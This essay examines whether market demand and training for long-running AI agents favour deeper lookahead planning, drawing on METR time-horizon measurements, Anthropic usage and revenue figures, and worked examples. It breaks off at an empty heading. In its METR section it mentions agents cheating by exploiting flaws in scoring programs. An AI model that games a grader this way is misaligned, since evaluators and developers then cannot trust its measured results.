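# Does commercial demand for long-running AI agents select for deeper planning?

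## Planning depth, task length and what a market can select for

AI agents are "models using tools in a loop", as a staff member of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, put it at a company conference (Willison, 2025). The language model reads an instruction, picks an action such as running a program or searching a folder, receives the result, and picks again, until it finishes the job or some limit stops the loop. Companies now sell agents for software projects and office work that would take a person days. Such work may not require foresight, and customers who pay for the work may not be paying for foresight. Seeing why requires distinguishing several things that the word "planning" usually covers.

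### Agents, harnesses and long tasks

Many products that use language models are not agents. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of model calls beforehand, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. An agent therefore needs feedback from its environment at every step. For example, it edits a file, runs the tests, reads which ones failed, and decides what to do next.

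Much of what an agent can do depends on the software around the model, which Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call the harness in *The Horizon Gap*. The harness runs the agent's loop and tools, stores notes outside the model's working text, retries after a failure, and may divide the job among several copies of the model. A recurring finding in the 1,547 papers they surveyed is that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

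Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. The best-known measurements, in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, are based on how long the task takes a person, which is what "task length" ordinarily means. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and records how long they need. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve gives it a set chance of success, usually 50%. Step counts and human time can diverge, since an agent often writes in one go what a person builds up by trial and correction.

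### What planning depth is

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying those steps out. For example, an agent that books flights is planning when it decides to check every flight's times, baggage rules and reviews, then apply discounts, then choose based on cost and travel time. It is executing when it looks up the baggage rules for the ninth flight.

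Planning depth is the number of future steps whose consequences a system works out before it chooses its next action. An agent that always takes whatever looks best at the moment has a depth of zero. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this a step-wise greedy policy and contrast it with lookahead, in which the agent compares possible actions by simulating or estimating what would follow from each.

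*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) describes one way to do it. A call to a language model proposes a handful of actions. For each action, another call predicts the immediate reward and the situation that would result. If the search has not yet reached its maximum depth, it repeats the procedure from that imagined situation; once it has, a further call estimates how much reward still lies ahead. The score of an action is

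Q = r′ − λ + γV

where r′ is the predicted immediate reward, λ a fixed charge per step, V the estimated value of the next situation, and γ a discount on later reward. The agent takes the action with the highest score, and the maximum depth of the search is its planning depth. (V adds a guess about everything beyond that depth, so a shallow search with a good V can still choose well.)

Planning ahead costs money. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) calculates that a planner that looks one step ahead and considers five actions costs seven times as much as an ordinary agent loop, because it makes one call to propose the actions, five to simulate them and one to choose. If every simulated situation again offers five actions, a full search needs 30 simulations at depth two and 780 at depth four. Practical planners prune heavily, which reduces the extra cost but doesn't eliminate it.

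A longer written plan does not necessarily reflect deeper planning. An agent can produce a 400-line checklist just by listing the contents of a folder. *The AI Agent Index* would still credit such an agent with long-term planning, since its 2025 edition asks only whether a system can reason about how to approach a problem, construct a plan and execute it step by step. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) distinguishes between committing to a fixed list, following one path and revising it after each result, and constructing several competing courses of action at a decision point. It counts only the last as search. Revising a plan along the way is useful, but it responds to problems that have already occurred.

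Wang and colleagues go further and treat ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which models write out before answering, as greedy too. This modelling assumption seems too strong to describe every case. For example, a model that writes "if we store the records this way, the largest customer will overload one machine" has looked ahead in its written reasoning.

Running time is also a poor guide to planning depth. An agent can run for a week just monitoring a mailbox, while a chess program can search many moves ahead in under a second. METR warns that a time horizon does not measure how long an agent can act alone; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

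A system can gain planning depth without acquiring long-term goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the chess program as an example of a goal-directed system because the program prefers winning to losing. It looks far ahead within the game, but its goal ends when the game does. Conversely, a standing order that pays into a pension for forty years serves a distant purpose without looking ahead at all. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, care about the difference because goal-directedness is a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI, according to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) divides goal-directedness into six abilities that come in degrees, and lists planning separately from scale, which is sensitivity to effects over large distances and long times.

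### Two forty-hour jobs

Suppose two jobs would each take a competent engineer 40 hours. One is to upgrade 400 files to a new version of a programming library, at six minutes per file, and each file has its own test. The other is to design and build a data store that spreads its records over several machines.

In the file upgrade, a mistake in file 212 shows up within minutes, when the test fails, and takes about six minutes to fix. File 212 does not depend on how the agent handled file 30, so an agent with no lookahead will finish if it is careful with each file.

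In the data store job, the agent has to decide in hour 2 how to divide the records. It makes the obvious choice, dividing them by customer, and everything it builds on that choice over the next 33 hours works and passes its tests. In hour 35, the system is tested under realistic load. One customer accounts for a third of the traffic, which all goes to one machine, and the machine fails. Fixing this means redoing most of the job, so the early choice does harm that appears only much later. If the agent had spent a few minutes in hour 2 simulating how each way of dividing the records would perform under full load, it might have saved about thirty hours. The two jobs have the same task length, but looking ahead helps only with the data store.

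METR would object to calling the file upgrade a 40-hour task. It wants tasks to be coherent units that nobody can trivially split, so it would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and the upgrade as a six-minute task done 400 times. The objection is fair as far as measurement goes, but the customer still has 40 hours of labour to buy. And although METR's rule excludes divisible work, it doesn't guarantee that the remaining work needs foresight. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only in light of what one has already tried. That takes memory and a readiness to revise, but it may take very little lookahead.

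In simpler settings, too, a long task does not necessarily require deep planning. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, examined 155 video-game levels and grid puzzles that run for between 10 and 200 steps. They asked how many steps ahead an algorithm must search exhaustively before it can judge the resulting positions by playing on at random. In about two-thirds of the environments, one step was enough, since the action that did best when followed by random moves was also the best action under perfect play. Random play to the end samples distant consequences, so the future may still have mattered in these games, but a very crude estimate of it was enough. Software projects differ from Atari games, but there is no general rule that a 200-step task requires a search 200 steps deep, or even ten.

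### What buyers can select for

Selection pressure is the tendency of purchases and training choices to favour systems with a given property, whether or not anyone asks for it.

1. Buyers see results, price and speed. They do not see planning depth.
2. Developers train and release what sells.
3. So the market favours a property only through its effect on results, price or speed.
4. Retries, automatic tests and human review also improve results, at a price of their own.
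5. So the market favours planning depth only where depth improves what buyers see more cheaply than retries, tests or review do.

Customer support is the clearest example of the opening premise. Anthropic mentions several companies that charge only when their agent resolves a case, so the bill doesn't depend on how the agent did it. Training also rewards results. METR (2026) points out that developers train models extensively on tasks that software can grade automatically, and a grader that runs tests scores the finished program, not the deliberation behind it. Anthropic also tells its customers to find the simplest solution possible and to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves outcomes. A buyer who follows that advice will try a substitute for deeper planning, such as a second attempt, before an elaborate planner.

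In the data store example, lookahead can be cheaper or more expensive than retrying, depending on how often the agent uses it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent without lookahead picks a workable division of the records half the time, that the load trial exposes every bad one, and that each attempt is independent of the last. The agent will then need two complete runs on average to deliver a working store. An agent that simulates five actions at every step makes seven runs' worth of model calls, so even if it never fails, it costs more than three times as much as retrying. But looking ahead only at the decision in hour 2 adds about 1% to the cost of a 500-step run, which makes lookahead much cheaper than retrying. Something or someone must first recognise that this decision is the one that matters. An experienced engineer looking at the design in hour 2 might do so in ten minutes,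 but that is human review, which substitutes for depth in the agent.

Retrying also has limits that the arithmetic doesn't account for. When METR ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. More attempts don't help on tasks where the agent always fails. They also help little when no test can distinguish a good result from a bad one, and METR notes that some work of this kind is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Deeper planning has its best commercial prospects in work where the damage comes late, the tests are weak and the agent tends to repeat the same mistake.

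Ngo expects a more general pressure. *AGI safety from first principles* argues that agents that strategise about effects over long time horizons will generally do better in complex environments, and that economic incentives will push researchers towards the training methods that produce the most agentic systems, because those systems will be the most useful. The five-step argument is compatible with this, but it makes the strength of the pressure depend on the tasks. If most paid work resembles the file upgrade, the pressure is weak. Ngo also holds that agency has to be developed in training and does not emerge from high intelligence alone. If that is wrong for planning, customers could get deeper planners without their purchases having favoured them, and a rise in planning depth would be poor evidence that the market had selected for it.

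### Four explanations of growing task length

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizons METR measures have kept growing, although models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. At least four things could explain the growth, and we would expect different evidence for each.

**Deeper planning.** If models now work out more of the consequences before they act, they should improve much more on jobs like the data store than on jobs like the file upgrade. An older model given a good plan should largely catch up with a newer one. Interfering with a model's lookahead should hurt performance most on jobs where the bad effects of a choice appear late.

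**More reliable steps.** If each step succeeds independently with probability p and no error can be repaired, the chance of completing t steps is p to the power t. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. Sinha and colleagues use this relation to show how small gains in accuracy can allow much longer tasks, but they stress that real models sometimes correct themselves and that their accuracy changes during a task. If more reliable steps explain the growth in task length, it should occur even when the model gets the whole plan in advance, and the file upgrade should benefit at least as much as the data store.

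**Skill at harder steps.** Some tasks take a person all day because of one awkward bug. If long tasks are generally like this, success would depend more on the difficulty of the hardest step than on the number of steps, and one well-timed hint should rescue a failing run. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives some reason to take this seriously. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI rises very unevenly with the time a person needs, and hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Human time seems to be a proxy for something else, at least over part of the range, but the curve doesn't show what.

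**Planning supplied by people or the harness.** Programmers can split a task into a fixed sequence of steps so that each model call is easier, which Anthropic calls prompt chaining. Cotra (2026) observes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that month-long projects are easier to divide than one-hour tasks. If this kind of division explains the growth in task length, changing the harness should change task length considerably even with the same model, and a new model in a bare loop should bring little improvement. In some harnesses, a central model divides the task, so the planning does happen inside a model. But dividing a task involves lookahead only if the model compares different divisions by their likely results.

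For METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers read samples of failed runs and noticed great improvement in tool use, in adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them as older agents did, and in parts of tasks that require logical reasoning or code generation. These observations fit rather well with the explanation that agents became more reliable at each step and better at harder steps. They are only weak evidence against deeper planning, because a record of an agent's actions may not show what it compared before acting.

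More than one of these explanations may be true, and deeper planning is especially hard to distinguish from skill at harder steps. If a newer model avoids dividing the records by customer, it may have simulated the load. Or its training text may have included many complaints from engineers about this exact mistake, in which case it made a difficult choice well with a planning depth of zero. The customer gets the same working data store either way and has no reason to care which happened. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs a problem too unfamiliar for recall to help, or an experiment that interferes with the lookahead itself.

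## Which long tasks companies buy and developers train for

The file upgrade and the data store are invented examples. How strongly the market favours foresight depends on how much paid work resembles each. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which regularly publishes studies of how customers use its products. In October 2026 it also described its business to US regulators in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before it sells shares to the public.

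### Where the money goes

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, thirteen times as much as a year earlier, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*. About 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months supplied 74% of the revenue for that period. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) put OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $40 billion in August, with the caveat that the two companies may count revenue differently.

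Coding comes first. In February 2026 the coding agent Claude Code had a run rate above $2.5 billion out of Anthropic's $14 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). That is about 18%, and it understates the demand for coding because many developers reach the same models through other companies' tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls, or single actions, that customers' agents made through its programming interface. Software engineering accounted for almost half, and no other field for more than a few percent. (The sample counts actions, so it gives extra weight to work that takes many of them, as coding does.)

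Spending per person is even more lopsided. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the filing that business users who don't write code spend an average of less than $75 a month on Claude. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison puts his use of coding agents at about $1,000 a month each with Anthropic and OpenAI, at the prices they charge developers. He is one unusually heavy user, but the gap gives some idea of why coding agents dominate the accounts.

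Office work is growing from this low base. Anthropic sells Cowork, an agent that reads files, operates applications and carries out multi-step tasks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work*, Anthropic examined 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026, and about half were business operations and text work, such as reports, checklists and presentations. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, warns against extrapolating from programmers, since early customers often differ from the wider market. Companies may build more software when it gets cheaper, but an insurer doesn't get more claims by processing them faster.

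Researchers mostly buy help with data analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that it made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions in a study of research use. The scientists surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results than analysis. Both come early in a project, when a bad choice of question or dataset can spoil months of work. For now, researchers seem to hand over more of the work that follows those choices.

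Agents that run for days or on a schedule are a newer product. Anthropic's Managed Agents service, still in beta, rents out the agent loop and workspace for long jobs, and subscribers can schedule Claude to repeat a task. Many such jobs need little foresight. When Anthropic had Claude rate tool calls for autonomy from 1 to 10, routine health checks on computer systems scored 8.0, meeting reminders 7.6 and watching a mailbox for urgent messages 7.5. Simulated break-ins (8.3) and cryptocurrency trading (7.7) also scored high, and looking ahead might well help with those tasks.

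A large research run can also be wide without being deep. Sacra describes a project that used about 950 Claude agents to search biological datasets for 21 hours. The agents used 210 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), or about 221,000 each on average. Much of the project's size probably came from searching many places at once.

### How long agents work before someone steps in

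Anthropic measures how long each Claude Code turn lasts, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of turns last less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

That growth is weak evidence of better planning, because it was smooth across model releases, and a gain in the models' own ability should have produced jumps. Anthropic suggests that heavy users came to trust the tool, gave it more ambitious jobs and benefited from improvements to the product. As users gain experience, they shift from approving each action to watching for trouble. Newer users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt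 more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

The reasons for stopping are more directly relevant to planning. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. Claude most often stopped on its own to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), and people most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

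So at many of the points where a job could proceed in several ways, a person chooses which one. This is some evidence that people supply part of the planning, but it is weaker than it looks because an agent that lists three approaches may already have worked out where each leads and rejected others. The figures are also affected by product features that make the agent propose a plan before it starts work.

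How much people delegate depends at least as much on the product as on the model. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compared similar requests in different products. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but only a single human prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code sessions use the most capable models far more often, but even with the same mid-sized model, Sonnet, they scored 0.26 points higher on a five-point scale of how much Claude decided for itself.

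By August 2026, Anthropic's own staff were using agents much more heavily than the typical customer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that interactive agents' hours outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees build tools to monitor the output instead. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) cites the same research as showing that an agent in an interactive session spends 80% of the time waiting for a person to answer. A company with that problem has reason to want agents that ask fewer questions, which it could get through better foresight in the agent or a clearer brief at the start.

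### Which purchases resemble the data store

Three features of a task affect whether looking ahead is worthwhile. If software can check the result, the agent can try something and see whether it works. If steps can be undone, a wrong step does little harm. If early choices cause harm that appears only later, checking and undoing come too late to help much. The table sorts the main purchases by these features.

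| Purchased work | Can software check the result? | Can the agent undo its steps? | Do early choices carry delayed costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs, updating existing code | Usually, with tests | Yes, until release | Seldom |
| Designing and building new systems | Partly; tests rarely cover later growth | Single edits yes, the design only by rebuilding | Often |
| Data analysis for research | Partly; the code can run and the conclusion still be wrong | Usually | Often, through the choice of data and method |
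| Reports, checklists, presentations | Rarely | Yes, until someone sends them | Seldom |
| Scheduled monitoring and reminders | Mostly | Not once a message has gone out | Seldom |
| Customer service | Partly; a closed case may reopen | Often not, after a refund or an email | Sometimes |

Most of these entries are judgements. Only the column on undoing steps is based on a direct measurement. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made that assessment too, from limited context. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 500 calls would still contain four, though they probably cluster in certain kinds of work.

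The low figure is less reassuring about problems that appear later. In the data store job, the agent could undo any of its edits with a single command, yet dividing the records by customer still wasted about thirty hours. Anthropic's sample cannot show such cases because it contains isolated actions that cannot be connected into a run. The last column of the table is therefore based on general knowledge of the work, not on usage data.

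The evidence on checking is indirect. Coding agents routinely run tests, which is part of why coding suits them. But 21% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to gather diagnostic information or test results, so even in software the agent apparently can't always check its work without help.

The filing's featured example of Claude Code is a job at the far end of the table. NASA engineers used it to plan and write navigation commands for the Perseverance rover on Mars, where nobody can free a stuck vehicle by hand. Rijo points out that the example isn't commercial. Most of what companies buy looks closer to the first and fourth rows, and the second row is the main reason for doubt. Nobody outside the vendors can tell how much coding revenue comes from designing new systems and how much from maintaining old ones.

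### How demand reaches training

A developer whose new model finishes less of the work that customers bring will soon see the effect in its sales. Lorica notes that models released in the six months before September accounted for more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Sacra describes companies that use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them as new releases change which model does a task best.

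Developers respond partly by building or buying practice environments. An environment for a coding agent might contain a copy of a software project, a request to add a feature, the tools to do it and a hidden set of tests. One for office work might contain a mock inbox and a spreadsheet, with a program that checks the final figures. The model attempts each task many times, the tests or checking program score each attempt, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning, and the reward often comes only at the end of an attempt.

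The simplest version of the method gives every action in an attempt the same credit,

A = R − b

where R is the reward for the finished attempt and b the average reward over attempts at the same task. If A is positive, training makes all the actions in the attempt more likely. If it is negative, training makes them all less likely.

Suppose a model practises on the data store (the numbers here are invented). In 80% of attempts it divides the records by customer, and 10% of those attempts pass the final load test because of late repairs. In the other 20% it spreads the records evenly, and 60% of those pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward b is 0.2. The average A is −0.1 for attempts that divide the records by customer and +0.4 for attempts that spread them evenly. Training therefore shifts the model towards spreading the records evenly, even though the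 grader did not assess hour 2 and nobody asked for planning.

Whether this training teaches the model lookahead depends much more on the variety of the environments than on the length of the tasks. If spreading records evenly is right in every practice task, the model can earn full marks by habit, with a planning depth of zero. If the right division depends on the traffic in each task, a fixed habit will often fail, and attempts in which the model first wrote out how the load would fall on each machine should pass more often. Those written sentences are actions too, so they get the same positive credit, and training strengthens the practice of working out consequences.

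The same reward can strengthen trial and error. Suppose an agent without foresight picks a workable division half the time, and one that simulates the load first picks it 80% of the time. If the environment allows only one build, they pass 50% and 80% of their attempts. If it allows five, with a load test after each and independent choices, they pass 96.9% and 99.97%, which shrinks foresight's advantage from 30 percentage points to about three. Nearly half of the successful attempts by the agent without foresight now involve noticing a failure and starting again, so training strengthens that as well. A developer can restore some of foresight's advantage by deducting from the reward for each token or hour, which penalizes rebuilding.

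Long attempts are also harder to learn from, because a single score at the end has to cover perhaps 500 actions. An attempt with a good choice at step 20 often fails because of a mistake at step 430. Good choices still score better on average, but the model needs many more attempts before the effect of one early choice can be distinguished from noise. Developers can speed up learning by adding rewards along the way, for instance for each test passed, but these favour choices that look good early. In the data store job, they would reward the bad division, since everything built on it passes its tests for 33 hours.

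METR observes that training concentrates on tasks that can be graded automatically. This suggests that agents get more practice on the tasks in the table's first row than on those in its second, whatever customers would prefer. Some training also reduces the agent's need for foresight. For example, Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, which hands part of the decision back to a person.

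### What each way of charging rewards

Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much work its models do. Sacra puts usage charges at 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions at 21%. Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens that its Opus 5.5 model reads and $20 per million that it writes, including reasoning tokens.

A buyer who pays by the token pays for every possible outcome the agent simulates while planning. Elaborate planning would raise the bill immediately, while any savings from avoided mistakes would come later or never. Such a buyer has reason to reward whatever lowers the cost of a finished task. In its filing, Anthropic advertises that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Fewer mistakes could produce such a saving, but so could shorter answers or a lower price per token.

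Buyers pay attention to cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that one company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month, and quotes the head of another firm on the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models. Pressure to cut spending mostly discourages search at every step.

Elapsed time costs almost nothing compared with tokens. Managed Agents charges $0.08 for each hour that a session is active, so a week of continuous work adds $13.44 to the token bill, which is the price of 672,000 output tokens from Opus 5.5. Customers therefore have little reason to mind if an agent takes a week, as long as it isn't generating tokens the whole time.

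Subscriptions reverse some of these incentives. Someone who pays $100 or $200 a month for a Max plan pays nothing extra for deeper deliberation until the allowance runs out, and will favour the agent that finishes the most work within it. The vendor pays for the compute used to simulate each possible future, so it has an incentive to keep the agent's reasoning short wherever customers won't notice.

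Under outcome pricing, as with the support firms that bill only for resolved cases, the vendor also bears the cost of failed attempts. This arrangement seems the most favourable to foresight, since expensive mistakes reduce the vendor's own margin, but it rewards foresight only over the period the contract covers. Someone has to decide when a case counts as resolved, and problems can appear after that. If an agent closes a complaint on Monday with a promise that causes a dispute in March, the vendor will already have been paid. The most important delayed costs may fall outside the contract period.

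Anthropic's usage data hint that people doing more valuable work mainly take more turns with the model, and are only slightly more likely to have it deliberate longer. In chat and Cowork, users can turn on extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it answers. The June report compared work typical of the best-paid and worst-paid thirds of occupations. The better-paid work used 2.07 times as many tokens, with 1.53 times as many turns and 1.34 times as much output per turn. But users turned on extended thinking in 34% of those conversations, compared with 31% for the worst-paid third. Extended thinking isn't the same as lookahead, and these are mostly short conversations, so the comparison is weak evidence about week-long projects.

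Sales figures cannot show whether commercial demand selects for deeper planning, because they measure what people will pay for results, not how an agent reached them. Sacra mentions that the accounting firm PwC reportedly cut an underwriting process from 10 weeks to 10 days. An agent could have saved that time by foreseeing which documents the underwriters would need, or simply by reading each document faster. A consultant could also have saved it by redesigning the process before any agent was used.

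## What time-horizon measurements record

METR measures time horizons without involving customers. It chooses tasks, times people on them, and then has agents attempt the same tasks alone. No consultant redesigns the work beforehand, and nobody chooses between approaches partway through. The resulting score therefore reflects an agent's own ability more closely than sales figures can, though it doesn't show how the agent achieved it.

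### From timed tasks to a single number

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with stated success criteria and a program that scores the result. To time most of the tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average. They get much the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The professionals have little or no prior knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task corresponds to two hours of a new hire's work.

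METR then picks a harness for the model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks. The agent attempts every task in the main set six times, each time from scratch and within a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs where the agent cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. If a model cheats so often that reviewers cannot tell which successes are genuine, nobody can state a horizon for it.

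The last step is to fit a curve to the results. If t is the time that people need for a task, the predicted chance of success is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and β determines how steeply success falls. Because the formula uses the logarithm of human time, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor. The horizon for any other success rate p is

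t_p = h × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, puts h for GPT-5 at 214 minutes. With an illustrative β of 0.6, the curve predicts success on 89% of attempts at 20-minute tasks, 50% at 214 minutes and 21% at 16 hours. The 80% horizon is then 214 × 2^(−1.386/0.6), or about 43 minutes.

The same two numbers, h and β, determine both horizons, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement of reliability. One of the method's main authors points out in a note for METR that better results on the tasks a model usually fails can lower its 80% horizon, because extra successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve. A growing gap between the two horizons could therefore mean worse performance on short tasks or better performance on long ones.

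### A steady trend with wide error bars

METR's original data, from March 2025, showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019. For the January 2026 version, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the suite from 170 to 228, and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. But for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131, and for those since 2024 from 109 to 89. METR attributes the change mainly to the new mix of tasks, which lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for recent ones. (The two versions also covered somewhat different sets of models.)

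The table shows how far horizons rose in three years. METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs and refitting the curve each time.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
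| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from Cotra, who works at METR and doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The suite held 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. That leaves few long tasks that it never solved, so the data hardly constrain where the curve crosses 50%. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, since METR had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

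*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's update of 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate. The older figures depended heavily on a few long tasks, so "about a working week" probably means little more than "tens of hours".

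The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that shortens every task by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate, because it shifts all the horizons together, but an error that grows with task length would. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

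Fithian found that among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Horizons rose seventeenfold from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of that rise falls within this range, so it overstates the gain in ability. Over the next nine months, horizons rose from 60 minutes to 5.3 hours, doubling about every 3.7 months, and that rise is entirely above the range. This is a rough check, based on two models with wide intervals, but it suggests that the flat range doesn't explain the recent speed.

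### Long tasks that need no foresight

METR's rule against splittable tasks is meant to leave what the note by one of its authors calls serial labour, where a later step needs the result of an earlier one. Such labour can require little foresight, as in debugging, METR's typical case. Suppose a company's daily sales report is wrong. The agent runs a test, finds that some evening sales appear under the next day, and corrects the time zone. The totals are then too high because some orders appear twice, which the first fault had hidden. The agent removes the duplicates, and the report becomes so slow that it never finishes. Three people could not have split this work, because each fault appeared only after the previous repair. But the agent never needs to work out what would follow from a choice several steps later.

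Good debuggers look ahead a little. They may choose a test because either result would rule out half the possible causes, which requires working out the consequences of one step. Occasionally they must choose between a redesign and a quick patch that may cause trouble much later. But most wrong guesses in debugging do little harm, because the next test exposes them and the agent can undo the change.

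As in training, the value of foresight depends largely on whether the agent can test and rebuild during the run. If the data store were a METR task, METR would record 40 hours of human time whether the agent could run the load test itself or the test ran only during final scoring, but a bad early choice would make the agent fail only in the second case. In both cases, the score would miss harm that appears later, such as when a way of dividing the records works at first but has to be undone when the company expands abroad.

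A direct test would be to label each task by when its early mistakes become apparent and fit a separate curve to each group. If deeper planning drives the trend, horizons should have risen especially fast on tasks where mistakes stay hidden until the end. The January suite is too small for this test. Splitting its 31 long tasks evenly would leave about 15 in each group, and according to METR's note, the data are already insufficient for some subset analyses.

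METR's measurements are evidence against the explanation that time horizons grew because people did more of the planning, at least within METR's own task suite. None of the tasks involves interaction with a person, so people cannot have done the planning during the run. People do some of the planning beforehand, because a well-specified task already defines what to build and when it is finished, but METR's older tasks were also well specified.

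The harness also seems to have contributed little. When METR moved from its own evaluation software to a widely used alternative, it ran three models on the new tasks in both. The horizons were 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3. These differences are much smaller than a fivefold rise in nine months. However, the two research setups may be much more like each other than like a commercial product that divides work among many agents. METR also chooses a harness for each model, sometimes a vendor's own, such as Claude Code, so better harnesses could account for part of the growth in later figures.

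The other three explanations are harder to separate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) suggested that agents often struggled more with stringing together longer sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps. This is some evidence that skill at harder steps was not the main limit at the time. But an agent can fail to string actions together by making a mistake at step 40 or by choosing the wrong approach at step 1, and only the second is a planning failure. The way success rates fall as tasks get longer gives some further clues about these causes.

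### Messy work and judgement

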